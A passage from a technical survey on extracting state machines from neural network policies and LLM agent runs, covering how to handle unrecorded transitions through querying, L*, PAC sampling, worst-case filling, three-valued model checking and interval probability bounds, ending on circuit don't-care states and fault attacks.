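| Same dataset, with 10% of steps replaced at random | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| A different dataset | 0.00 to 0.51 |

Cho and colleagues also built one machine from the runs of four language models and found that it replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the structure more than the language model does. That may be right, but this test included no new model, so the figures of 0.962 to 0.990 are a better guide to what happens with one. All four models are from 2025, and newer agents could differ more.

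The low figures in the last two rows are a strength, because these machines leave their blanks empty and so fail visibly on an unfamiliar run. If a minimizer had filled every blank, the machine would have replayed the unfamiliar steps without warning.

The choice of runs also determines which transitions are missing from the extracted model. For the coding agent SWE-agent, successful runs gave a machine with 9 states and 16 transitions, and failed runs gave one with 25 states and 60 transitions. Cho and colleagues' measure of overlap implies that the two machines share 13 transitions, so the other 47 transitions from the failed runs are missing from the machine built from successful runs.

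*SKILL-DISCO* (2026) builds reusable skills from successful runs, which suits that purpose, but a model for predicting failures also needs the failed runs. In the customer-service tasks, however, successful and failed runs produced machines with the same structure that differed only in how often each transition occurred.

Cho and colleagues' method creates new blanks by dropping any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This simplifies the machine, but anyone who wants a Good–Turing estimate should count these transitions before dropping them.

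They also calculate that about 693 independent runs are enough to find all 51 of SWE-agent's transitions with 95 percent probability, if each appears in at least 1 percent of runs. The calculation does not cover rarer transitions, which could include the most serious failures.

Other systems can hide unfamiliar behavior. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes software that groups the steps of agent runs into clusters, so that each run becomes a path through a state machine. The simplest version assigns each new step to the nearest cluster, even if the step resembles none of them. Dar warns that when behavior changes, an old set of clusters can "force a stale lens on new data". An experimental version can label a step "none of these", which would leave new behavior visible as a gap.

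### When a simple model extrapolates correctly

A simplified model can still match the original network on new data. A version of Friedman and colleagues' bracket network simplified with one-hot attention matched the original on new arrangements, including sequences of more than 32 brackets. Versions simplified by clustering or dimension reduction matched it less well on the same test sets.

The likely reason is that one-hot attention describes what the network already did. In earlier studies, Transformers that had learned this task put almost all their attention on one bracket. If the network still does so on new arrangements, the simplification changes very little. On deeper sequences, the network put more of its attention on other brackets, so the simplification was no longer accurate and the predictions diverged.

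The other two methods kept whatever varied most in 1,000 training sequences. A feature can vary little in familiar sequences and still be essential in unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar data when fitting the simplification might reduce the gap, although the simplification could still miss features that the network represents only weakly.

Cho and colleagues' machines extrapolated to new orders of steps for a similar reason. In the three datasets where the researchers measured how predictable the steps were, knowing the previous step removed 51 to 68 percent of the uncertainty about the next one. A machine that stores only the last step therefore captures much of the pattern, which held in new runs from the same dataset but not in other datasets, where the agents had different tools and tasks.

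Size alone doesn't explain which models extrapolate well, since the robot's AB and BC machines are equally small. A simple model works in a new situation if the regularity that justified the simplification still holds there. The AB machine, for example, relies on the network treating memories A and B alike when given an obstacle reading. Running the network on a memory from B together with an obstacle reading would test whether it does.

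## Querying the policy to fill the blanks

After extracting a model from a policy, we still have the policy. The network returns an action even for new inputs, so we can often run it to see what the robot does at (B,x) instead of guessing. The difficult parts are setting up the situation and knowing how far to trust the result. Some methods need only the usual environment, while others need access to the network's memory or a simulator that can restart from any state.

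### Adding noise to the rollouts

The easiest way to reach new cells is to make the agent act at random some of the time. Koul and colleagues did this 30 percent of the time to get varied data for their autoencoders, and such runs can also fill table cells. In their networks, the next memory depends on the current memory and observation, not on the action the agent carries out. A random action therefore changes which cells the run reaches without corrupting the entries, as long as the log records the action the policy would have chosen.

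Noise seldom takes the agent far from its usual path, though. Pong has three actions, so at a noise rate of 30 percent each particular wrong move has a probability of about 0.1 per step. A situation that requires five particular wrong moves in a row arises about once in 100,000 attempts. *SUN* (2026), which trains agents to explore, describes the general problem that a run can reach rare states only by passing through common ones many times. In its simplest grid worlds, every method eventually visited every state, but some still spent most of their steps in small regions.

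### Resetting the simulator

If the simulator can save and restore its state, the tester doesn't have to run the policy from the start. The tester can restore a moment when the robot was in B, put an obstacle in front of it, and run a single step. The network's memory vector has to be restored too, because an empty memory corresponds to a different row of the table. The robot's rollouts reached B twice, after one clear reading and after two. If B is a cluster of memory vectors, the vectors from both visits are worth testing because they could produce different actions.

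*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains agents with resets on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. The method saves intermediate states from successful runs and starts new runs from them. The policy takes as input a text history of its instruction, actions and observations, so restoring that history also restores the policy's memory.

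The training method favors recent saved states so that states from earlier, weaker policies don't dominate. A tester would want those older states, as well as states from failed runs, because the finished agent may avoid them.

### Letting the extracted model drive

If the extracted model controls the agent, its mistakes lead to situations that never occurred in the network's own runs, where the model is likely to make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a model erring in a fraction ε of the situations its expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 200 steps, that is up to 40 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

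Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data from the situations that the model itself reaches:

1. Record the expert's runs and fit a model to them.
2. Let the model control the agent, and record where it goes.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, fit a new model to all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The expert can be a person or, in extraction, the network. Ross and colleagues prove that mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the run if some model of the chosen type fits the collected data well.

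Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapt this method to extract decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the network's estimate Q(s,a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. It samples each state for the tree's training data in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a),

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the network chooses. For example, if hitting an obstacle costs the robot 100 points and an unnecessary stop costs 1, a state with an obstacle appears 100 times as often as a state with a clear path. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the networks' perfect scores on cart-pole, a toy version of Pong, and Atari Pong with the positions supplied as numbers instead of pixels.

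This weighting is designed to produce a high reward, which is different from fidelity to the network. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which one model nearly always agrees with the network but earns nothing because it errs at a critical state, while another disagrees on a large share of steps and earns almost the full reward. The weights may also be least reliable in unfamiliar states, where Witty and colleagues found that their Amidar network overestimated its future reward.

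Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong tree got a perfect score, but when they checked it with a solver that covers every permitted starting position, the solver found one from which the tree loses. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

DAgger and VIPER fill the blanks that the extracted model reaches when it is in control, which is what we need if the model will replace the network. If the network stays in control, it may never reach many of those blanks, and in a rearranged warehouse it could still reach others that neither method has filled.

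### Querying one cell at a time

A tester with access to the network's internals can query it about a situation without reaching that situation. In the modified networks of Koul and colleagues, the tester can take any memory code and any feature code from the table, decode both into vectors, and run the recurrent unit on them. Encoding the result gives the next memory code, and the network's output gives the action.

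One of their Pong tables has 380 states and 374 symbols, so filling every cell takes 380 × 374 = 142,120 forward passes (single runs of the network from input to output). This probably takes seconds, since the memory has only 32 numbers and the passes skip the layers that process the image. But some passes may produce a memory code that has no row yet. Each new code adds another 374 cells, and there are at least 3⁶⁴ possible codes, so the process might not end soon.

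Once the table is full, partition refinement gives a unique smallest machine, so the result no longer depends on how a program fills blanks or breaks ties.

A full table could also help settle whether the Pong policy relies on memory or on the screen, which the recordings leave open. We would fill it by feeding every observation into every memory state, with a row for each memory state and a column for each observation. If all the entries within each row are the same, the network does not use the screen and only steps through a sequence. If all the entries within each column are the same, it uses only the current observation.

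### What an answer about an impossible situation means

Many of the 142,120 combinations probably can't occur in the game, but the network returns an action for them anyway. These actions are evidence of how the network computes its outputs, as in the Pong test above, but they don't predict what the agent will do unless the combinations later become possible, for example because a camera freezes.

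Answers about impossible situations can also make the model larger. Suppose two memory states lead to different actions only in a situation that can't occur. Partition refinement still keeps them separate, so the reader sees a distinction that never matters. If we can show that a combination of memory state and situation is impossible, it is better to leave its cell free when minimizing.

Another problem is that the vectors may be unfamiliar to the network. The modified network always works with decoded vectors, so for codes that occurred in the recording, only their combination is new. But the original network never received decoded vectors, which may differ from its real memory. The Breakout autoencoders, for example, reconstructed some rare states badly. To learn about the original network, we can save several of its real memory vectors for each code and pair them with real feature vectors.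 The answer is fairly trustworthy if all the pairs lead to the same action. Otherwise, the code is too coarse and the cell has no single correct entry.

Even with real vectors, training may never have shaped the network's response to an unusual pair. Another network trained in the same way could respond differently, so the answer applies only to the network we queried.

### Changing one feature at a time

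*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) maps where a policy without memory keeps choosing the same action. The method starts from one state, changes one feature by one step, and queries the policy on the new state. If the action is the same, it changes that state's features too, and it continues until every remaining neighbor gives a different action. This produces a connected region of states with the same action, and the smallest changes that would alter the action.

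Starting from 110 (an obstacle, a person and no load), the method would query the delivery robot at 010, 100 and 111. The robot never visited two of these states. If the rule is "stop if obstacle", the region consists of the four states with an obstacle, including 100 and 101. The queried states don't have to be reachable in the environment, so the method can go beyond the agent's own runs.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested it on the navigation task MiniGrid and on a taxi task whose states consist of the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination.

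| Policy and situation | Chosen action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained taxi, at the passenger | Drive north into a wall | 9 |
| Trained taxi, at the passenger | Pick up | 3 |
| Half-trained taxi, on its way to the passenger | Drive north (wrong) | 1 |
| Trained taxi, on its way to the passenger | Drive south | 125 |
| MiniGrid agent, lined up with the goal | Move forward | 16 |
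| MiniGrid agent, in another position | Move forward | 2 |

The three pickup states differ only in the destination, which shouldn't affect whether to pick someone up. A small region is therefore appropriate for pickup, which requires a precise position, while driving south should work from many places. Elashkin and Grumberg consider the two-state MiniGrid region a sign of brittleness, since almost any small change makes the agent turn. They also found states where the agent would turn towards a wall if it faced another way, which ordinary evaluation had not shown.

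Every action comes from the policy itself, so the map can't mispredict what the policy does. But the search takes longer as regions grow, and a version for complex games stops once it has found the smallest changes. The method also needs well-chosen features that can be turned back into an input for the policy, which is easy for a taxi's position but harder for a camera image.

### L* step by step

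Policies with memory must be queried with sequences. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that builds a state machine by querying a "teacher", the term for whatever supplies the answers. A membership query gives the teacher a sequence and returns the output. An equivalence query gives it a complete machine and returns either "correct" or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the machine is wrong.

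Suppose the robot's policy is really the AB machine, in which the robot stays stopped while an obstacle remains and otherwise stays in C once it gets there. L* keeps a table of sequences and starts with the empty sequence, after which the robot goes. L* then tries each observation. After x the robot stops, so x must lead to a new state. After y the robot goes, so for now L* treats y as leading back to the start. L* then extends x and finds that the robot stops after x, x and goes after x, y.

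Every sequence now matches one of two states, and L* proposes a machine that stops whenever it observes an obstacle. The teacher returns the counterexample x, y, x, already present in the original rollouts, where the robot keeps driving. This shows that a moving robot can respond to an obstacle in two ways, so L* adds a column for the action after one more obstacle.

| Observations so far | Action now | Action after one more x | State |
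|---|---|---|---|
| None | go | stop | AB |
| x | stop | stop | D |
| x, y | go | go | C |
| y | go | stop | AB |
| x, x | stop | stop | D |
| x, y, x | go | go | C |
| x, y, y | go | go | C |

Rows with the same two actions represent the same state, so the second proposal has three states, and it is correct. L* needed the actions after 11 sequences, which four short runs can supply. One of these sequences is y, x, the situation missing from the rollouts, which L* had to query to complete the new column. If the robot had driven on there, the row for y would have matched the row for x, y, and L* would have found the BC machine.

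*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest machine from a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, but that L* finds it in time polynomial in the number of states when it can use both membership and equivalence queries.

Membership queries alone aren't enough to identify a machine, a result that *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) credits to Edward Moore. A machine could behave differently after its thousandth obstacle, and no finite set of shorter tests would reveal it. Knowing the number of states in advance solves this, but the number of queries can then grow exponentially with the number of states.

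### A recurrent network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L* on networks that accept or reject strings. Membership queries are easy because they only require running the network. For equivalence queries, they build a second, rough machine by dividing the network's memory space into regions, starting with one region that covers the whole space.

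They then trace the L* machine and the rough machine side by side. Wherever the two conflict, they run the network to find out which is wrong. If the L* machine is wrong, they have a counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, they split one of its regions and start tracing again. Every counterexample is genuine because it comes from the network. But if the two machines agree, both could still be wrong in the same way.

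Weiss and colleagues compared this with checking random strings, using networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses among ordinary letters. Each extraction had 400 seconds.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on training strings | Deepest nesting learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Rough machine | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Rough machine | 99.98% | 8 |
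| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

(GRU and LSTM are two common types of recurrent network.) Random strings did worse because they rarely contain deeply nested, balanced parentheses.

The method also found behavior that normal testing had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no such error.

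However, finding an error is easier than finding a good model. For the email network, L* reached a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned. On simpler random languages, the extraction recovered the intended language exactly in 36 of 54 cases, but in one case it accepted a two-state machine that was a poor match.

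Applying L* to a policy takes extra work. Koul and colleagues noted that such methods would have to be extended to Moore machines, and the 2024 work on transformers has since done this. L* needs a finite list of observations, so a network that takes images as input needs something like the feature codes. It may also query sequences that the environment can't produce, which raises the same problems of interpretation as impossible cells.

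### How many agreeing samples are enough?

Nobody can run a network on every possible sequence, so equivalence queries are approximate in practice. Angluin suggested replacing them with random tests, which *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) explains using the term "probably approximately correct" (PAC) and two numbers, ε and δ. The error ε is the largest share of wrong predictions we will tolerate, and δ is the chance we accept that a model with a larger error passes the tests.

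If a single machine matches the network on every one of about 300 independent samples, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the machine's error is at most 1 percent.

L* may propose many machines, and each gives a wrong one another chance to pass. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) proves a guarantee for Moore machines that allows for this, with at least

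(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k ln 2)

samples for the k-th proposal. For the same error and confidence, that is 369 samples for the first proposal and 993 for the tenth. The chance of being misled at the k-th proposal is then at most δ/2ᵏ, and these chances add up to no more than δ. Ten proposals take about 6,800 samples in total, which is still cheap for a network in a simulator.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. For example, ordinary runs may never distinguish the AB and BC machines, but random strings with both observations equally likely would do so almost immediately, because about half of them start with y and later contain an x. Uniformly random strings aren't always better, though, as the parentheses experiment showed.

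*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses the same formula so that extraction works on any network that returns accept-or-reject decisions, without access to the network's memory. It samples uniformly from a set of trees, so its error rate is also measured on an artificial set. Marzouk makes the choice of source explicit by adding a reference language model to supply strings. For an agent, the tester could report one error rate for ordinary runs and another for runs with unusual starts.

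### When the teacher doesn't know

A network always returns an action, but a tester may still have no answer to give L*. The test might require driving a physical robot toward a person, the sequence might be impossible, or the memory vectors in one cluster might give different actions. "Don't know" is then safer than a doubtful answer. The computer scientist György Turán and co-authors distinguish teachers who sometimes answer "I don't know" from teachers who sometimes answer wrongly. L* cannot detect a wrong answer and may build extra states to fit it.

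Standard L* can't handle "don't know" answers either, because it needs a complete table. In *Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers*, Grinchtein and Leucker combine L*'s queries with a SAT solver, which searches for the smallest machine consistent with the answers received. If the teacher answers everything, the method is as efficient as L*. They tested it on minimizing tables with blanks. One version was more than 400 times faster than the older program BICA on one table, but on another even their best version took about one and a half times as long as BICA.

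*Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023) considers a teacher who has only a finite number of tests. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* tested a newer method on similar problems, in which the teacher knew only the outputs for 20 random strings of length 30 and all their prefixes, much like having 20 rollouts. The newer method solved 1,805 of 1,900 problems within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for the method of Moeller and colleagues. Most of the time went to the solver, not to the queries.

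Queries are worthwhile when they can produce new information, but they offer no advantage if the recordings are all we have. An older solver that received all the strings at once finished every problem with up to 21 states within the same time limit.

A teacher who can't answer two queries may still know how the answers relate. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) lets the teacher state that if one sequence belongs to the language, another must too. For example, in the robot's table, one clear reading and two clear readings both lead to B, so if the robot stops after y, x, it must also stop after y, y, x. Nobody has observed either sequence, but one test would settle both.

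*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) runs L* on computed strategies. It marks observation sequences that can't occur as "don't care" and uses "don't know" for sequences that can occur but for which the strategy has no action, for example because the planning program stopped looking ahead.

Two ways of replacing the don't-knows were tested. One treats them as don't-cares and minimizes the controller again. The other picks an action at random, weighted by how often the controller already takes each action for the same observation. In one task, a robot that doesn't know its position has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. Its controller had five nodes and succeeded with probability 0.75. Minimizing cut the controller to three nodes but lowered success to 0.67, while the random choice raised success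 to 0.90 with six nodes. In a refueling task, both methods raised success from 0.14 to 0.23.

These changes suited Bork and colleagues, who wanted a better controller and not a faithful description of the original strategy.

### Querying where small models disagree

When the number of queries must be kept small, the most useful queries are those for which equally good models predict different actions. Machine-learning researchers call this approach query by committee. For the robot, the AB and BC machines first differ after y, x, so the tester shows the robot a clear path and then an obstacle. The BC machine is wrong if the robot stops, and the AB machine is wrong if it drives on.

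The newer algorithm for incomplete teachers uses some of its queries on states that could still be the same as either of two others. It looks for a sequence that separates those two and tries it from the uncertain state. For B, which could match A or C, that sequence is a single obstacle.

Ruling out one machine doesn't prove that the other is right. Suppose the robot drives past the obstacle and its memory returns to A. It would then stop if a second obstacle came right after the first, which the BC machine doesn't predict, and the smallest correct machine would need all four states. The tester should therefore record the new memory code as well as the action, or add a second obstacle to the test.

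For a larger table, a program can repeat the same process:

1. Find several small machines that fit the data, for example by changing the order in which the solver tries its variables.
2. Find the shortest sequence on which two of them differ.
3. Run the policy on that sequence and add the result to the data.
4. Discard the machines that were wrong, and search again.

Finding the machines is the slow step. If there are too many disagreements to test, it makes sense to start with those the agent is likely to meet or those where a wrong prediction could hurt someone.

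This process can't find an error that all the small machines share. Suppose the original network's memory drifts slightly with each clear reading, and after 20 of them the robot no longer stops for obstacles. Every small machine would treat the twentieth clear reading like the second, so their outputs would match and the process wouldn't test this case. Finding the failure would take a long run or a random test that happened to include it.

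## Deciding what the remaining blanks should mean

An extracted table will usually still have blanks after careful testing, because the tester may have only the recordings or there may be more cells than anyone can query. Whoever uses the table has to fill the blanks by some rule or leave them open and work around them.

It helps to first set aside the blanks whose values don't matter. In the robot's table, (D,x) can't occur while the gate works, and (C,y) doesn't matter once an engineer cuts the power. Either cell could take any value, although an alarm would be a better entry for (D,x) in case the gate jams. Only (B,x), the obstacle after a clear path, still needs a decision.

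### Eight ways to fill a blank

| Rule | What it assumes | Robot at an obstacle in B | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | The simplest fit is right | Stops or drives on, depending on a tie-break | Compression |
| Self-loop | An unseen observation changes nothing | Drives on | Explaining an agent that ignores most observations |
| Error sink | Anything unrecorded is an error | No prediction | Spotting unfamiliar runs |
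| Most frequent branch | The agent does what it usually does | Drives on | Explaining typical runs |
| Nearest visited state | Similar memories lead to similar behavior | Does what it did in A or in C | Prediction close to the recordings |
| Random action | No better guess is available | Either | Running a controller that mustn't get stuck |
| Worst case | The blank leads to failure | Collides | Safety verification |
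| Best case | The blank leads to the highest reward | Succeeds | Exploration |

Two of these rules, the self-loop and the most frequent branch, can agree at one blank and disagree at another. B's only recorded exit leads back to B, so both rules make the robot drive on at (B,x). At (D,x), the self-loop keeps the robot stopped while the obstacle is there, but the most frequent branch makes it drive into the obstacle, because D's only recorded exit leads to C. Functional pruning also follows the most frequent branch, which is fine for finding out what a score depends on but predicts rare events poorly.

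An error sink is an extra state with no way out. It makes unfamiliar runs easy to notice, but it doesn't represent anything the agent does. A single unfamiliar step also ends the comparison, even if the agent returns to familiar behavior right afterwards.

The nearest-state rule needs a measure of distance, such as the number of positions in which two memory codes differ. If B's code differs from A's in three positions and from C's in five, the rule copies A's entry and the robot stops. Another autoencoder trained on the same data might place B closer to C. Even with a good measure, a network can respond differently to two memories that are close together.

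A random action can help a controller that must act, as it did for Bork and colleagues' grid robot, but it is a weak prediction. The warehouse robot stopped at one of its two recorded obstacles and drove past the other, so a random choice weighted by those records would predict a stop half the time.

### Assuming the worst or the best

The worst case depends on the question. If we are worried about collisions, the worst entry for (B,x) is one where the robot drives on, but if we are worried about late deliveries, it may be one where the robot stops and never restarts. Therefore, no single filled-in table is cautious for every purpose.

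A well-known use of the worst case comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent only on a fixed set of recordings. Those recordings don't show how the environment responds to some pairs of state and action, whereas the robot's table is missing the policy's response.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) learns a model of the environment from the recordings and then divides the state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the model's predictions for it are guaranteed to be close to the truth. Every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and where it receives a penalty at each step. *MOReL* then searches for the policy that does best in this pessimistic model. Without the penalty, the search tends to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by choosing a policy that goes somewhere unfamiliar because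 the model wrongly predicts a high reward there.

The guarantee is hard to check in practice. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method trains several models and treats a pair as unknown if the models' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. This test can miss errors that all the models share.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's score in the pessimistic model is at most its real score, apart from an allowance for errors in the known part and in the starting states. The pessimistic score can be much too low, however, if the policy soon reaches an unknown pair. Suppose that happens after T steps. Apart from the same allowance, the shortfall is at most

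(2R / (1 − γ)) × the average of γᵀ,

where R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, scores range from −100 to 100. A policy that reaches an unknown pair at step 10 could score up to 181 points too low, but at step 500 the limit is only 1.3 points.

This approach achieved state-of-the-art results in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a halting state, but gives it a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. Zero is pessimistic only if the agent would otherwise earn a positive reward. In a task like Acrobot, where the agent loses a point at every step, halting early would look attractive.

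Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, make the opposite assumption. Their agent starts with a model in which every action in every state earns the maximum reward, and it always follows the best plan under that model. It therefore tends to choose actions it hasn't tried. Either the reward is high, or the agent learns that it isn't and corrects the model. They prove that this leads to nearly optimal average reward in polynomial time.

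The same idea could help fill an extracted table. A second agent could earn a reward for steering the simulator towards blank cells, while a program logs what the original network would do in each one. This is best done in a simulator, because an optimistic agent in a real warehouse might drive at an obstacle to reach a blank cell.

Assuming that every blank leads to failure is useful for safety verification, because any property that holds under this worst-case assumption holds whatever the agent does in those states. But if a property fails, we can't tell whether the agent is dangerous or the table is just incomplete. To distinguish these cases, the check must allow a third answer besides "holds" and "fails".

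### Leaving the cell unknown

*Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) presents such a check for systems too large to explore fully. A partial state space contains only the states and transitions that the search has explored. In each state, a basic statement such as "the robot is stopped" can be true, false or unknown. One extra state stands for everything unexplored. Every basic statement is unknown in it, and it leads only to itself. It can stand for any continuation, including a return to an explored state or a move to a fifth memory state that no rollout reached.

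To combine statements, Bruns and Godefroid rank false below unknown and unknown below true. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown as it is. If the check returns true or false, that answer also holds for the full system.

They also describe a version for systems that respond to inputs, which marks each pair of state and input where transitions may be missing. This fits an extracted table closely. For the robot, the marked pairs are (B,x), (C,y) and (D,x).

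An ordinary model checker can handle the unknowns in two runs. In the pessimistic run, every unknown counts against the property, and in the optimistic run, every unknown counts in its favor. The property is true if it passes the pessimistic run, false if it fails the optimistic run, and otherwise unknown.

| Property of the robot | Pessimistic run | Optimistic run | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle as the first observation makes it stop | Passes | Passes | True |
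| Every obstacle makes it stop | Fails | Fails | False |
| The first obstacle it meets makes it stop | Fails | Passes | Unknown |

The first property depends only on (A,x), which has an entry. The second is false because the robot drove past an obstacle in C, and filling the blanks cannot change that. The third depends on (B,x). It holds in the AB machine and fails in the BC machine, so "unknown" is the right answer.

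On a sparse table, this kind of check will often return "unknown". One recorded violation shows that an "always" property is false. To show that the property is true, the check has to rule out a violation in every possible run, which it usually can't do once a run reaches a blank.

A conditional property is often more useful. For example, it is true that "the robot stops at the first obstacle, as long as it has stayed within recorded cells." The original property would also be true under the added assumption that obstacles never follow a clear path in this warehouse. That assumption might be wrong, but writing it down lets other people challenge it.

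### When "unknown" is too cautious

The two-run check sometimes returns "unknown" even though every completion gives the same answer. For example, the robot must either stop or not stop at (B,x), but the check finds "stop" unknown and "not stop" unknown, and combining two unknowns with "or" gives unknown.

This can also happen with less trivial questions. In *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, Godefroid and Piterman describe a short program with two whole-number variables, x and y, which start at 1 and 0, change once, and then return to 1 and 0. The change sets x to twice the output of an unknown function, so x must then be even, while y could be odd or even. Consider the claim that y is odd at some point, and that x is odd whenever y is. Only the change can make y odd, and x is even then, so the claim is false whatever the function does. The two-run check still returns "unknown"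 because each half of the claim is unknown on its own.

Bruns and Godefroid define an exact three-valued semantics in *Generalized Model Checking*. A property is true if it holds in all completions, false if it holds in none, and unknown only if it holds in some and fails in others. Deciding which value applies takes two searches, one for a completion that satisfies the property and one for a completion that violates it.

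The exact version takes more computation. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of each search, which depends on the logic needed to express the property. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length. EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems need doubly exponential time, where the exponent grows exponentially.

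| Logic | Example | Difficulty of the exact search | Time as the model grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | The robot is stopped or has no load | NP-complete | Looks at one state only |
| Propositional modal | The robot goes after any next observation | PSPACE-complete | At most quadratic |
| CTL (branching time) | The robot can always get back to its charger | EXPTIME-complete | At most quadratic |
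| LTL (linear time) | Every run reaches the charger | 2EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial, with a power that depends on the property |

The last row gives Godefroid and Piterman's correction of the earlier paper, which had put LTL in the same class as CTL. They also show that a simpler definition of completion, which compares only the possible runs, makes the LTL search easier, with running time linear in the size of the model.

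These figures are less of a problem in practice, because the extreme growth comes from the length of the property and most properties people want to check are short. An extracted table can be large, but even quadratic time is manageable for a machine with a few hundred states. Each run of the ordinary CTL check takes time proportional to the length of the property multiplied by the number of states and transitions, so it makes sense to run this check first and use the exact version only for important properties that come out unknown.

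Even the exact version can be too cautious for a table of memory codes. Bruns and Godefroid's completions allow the same unknown to be resolved differently on each visit, whereas a cell in the robot's table has a single correct entry. For example, the property "if the robot stops at its first obstacle in B, it also stops at any later one in B" holds in all 64 completions of the table, but the exact check would return "unknown". A program can try every completion when the table has three blanks, but not when it has a hundred thousand.

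### A range instead of a single rate

The same approach can put bounds on the probability of failure. Suppose the robot fails in 1 percent of episodes without leaving the recorded part of the table, and reaches a blank in another 4 percent. The true failure rate is then between 1 percent, if none of the episodes that reach a blank end in failure, and 5 percent, if all of them do.

A requirement can then be true, false or unknown, as before. "The robot fails in fewer than 6 percent of episodes" is true, "fewer than 0.5 percent" is false, and "fewer than 3 percent" is unknown.

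The width of the range equals the share of episodes that reach a blank, which the missing-mass methods estimate. More testing can narrow it. If three quarters of those episodes first reach a blank at (B,x), and the robot handles that situation safely in tests and finishes the episode, the range shrinks to between 1 and 2 percent. If it always crashes there, the range becomes 4 to 5 percent. Either result is much more informative than another thousand ordinary episodes.

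The 1 and 4 percent are estimates too. If they come from 1,000 independent episodes, of which 10 failed and 40 reached a blank, a 95 percent confidence interval for the whole range runs from about 0.5 to 6.5 percent.

Interval models apply this idea to each transition separately. Instead of a single probability, each transition gets a lowest and a highest value. For example, suppose the robot is leaving a loading bay and its next state is one of three:

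| Next state | Probability of moving there | Chance of failure from there |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 90–97% | 1% |
| Narrow aisle | 2–8% | 10% |
| Crash | 0–3% | 100% |

To find the highest failure rate, a program gives as much probability as it can to the most dangerous state, then to the next most dangerous, while keeping the total at 100 percent. Here the crash gets 3 percent, the narrow aisle 7 percent and the main aisle 90 percent, so the failure rate is 3 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 percent. To find the lowest rate, the program starts with the safest state instead. The probabilities are then 0, 3 and 97 percent, and the failure rate is about 1.3 percent. For a longer task, the program repeats this calculation backward from the end. A completely blank transition would have a range of 0 to 100 percent for every next state.

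Interval models usually let each state's probabilities vary independently. This makes the range too wide when one unknown fact, such as how slippery the floor is, affects many states. Hudák and colleagues avoid this by evaluating the controller on a finite list of complete environment models and taking its lowest value. The same method could be used with a list of ways to fill in an extracted table's blanks, but the result wouldn't cover any that are missing from the list.

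### What circuit designers learned about unused states

Circuit designers have dealt with unspecified states for decades and have found that don't-cares can be dangerous. A controller with seven states needs at least three bits of storage, which have eight possible patterns, so one is unused. Other encodings leave many more unused.

MITRE's *CWE-1245*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, warns that an attacker could push a circuit into an undefined state. The circuit might then be stuck until someone resets it, or the attacker might gain extra privileges. In the entry's example, the code handles only six of the eight values of a three-bit input. The remedy is to define every state and add a secure default for any that are unused. This takes extra logic, because the designer can no longer simplify the circuit by leaving the behaviour of unused states open. Some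 design software also deletes the recovery logic because it classifies the unused states as unreachable, so designers may have to tell it not to.

In *Security-Aware FSM Design Flow for Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities to Fault Attacks*, Nahiyan, Farahmandi and colleagues (2018) show how a filled-in don't-care can help an attacker. They studied a seven-state controller for SHA-256, which computes a short digital fingerprint of a message. The controller's "Valid" state releases the finished fingerprint, and the specification allows only one other state to lead to it.

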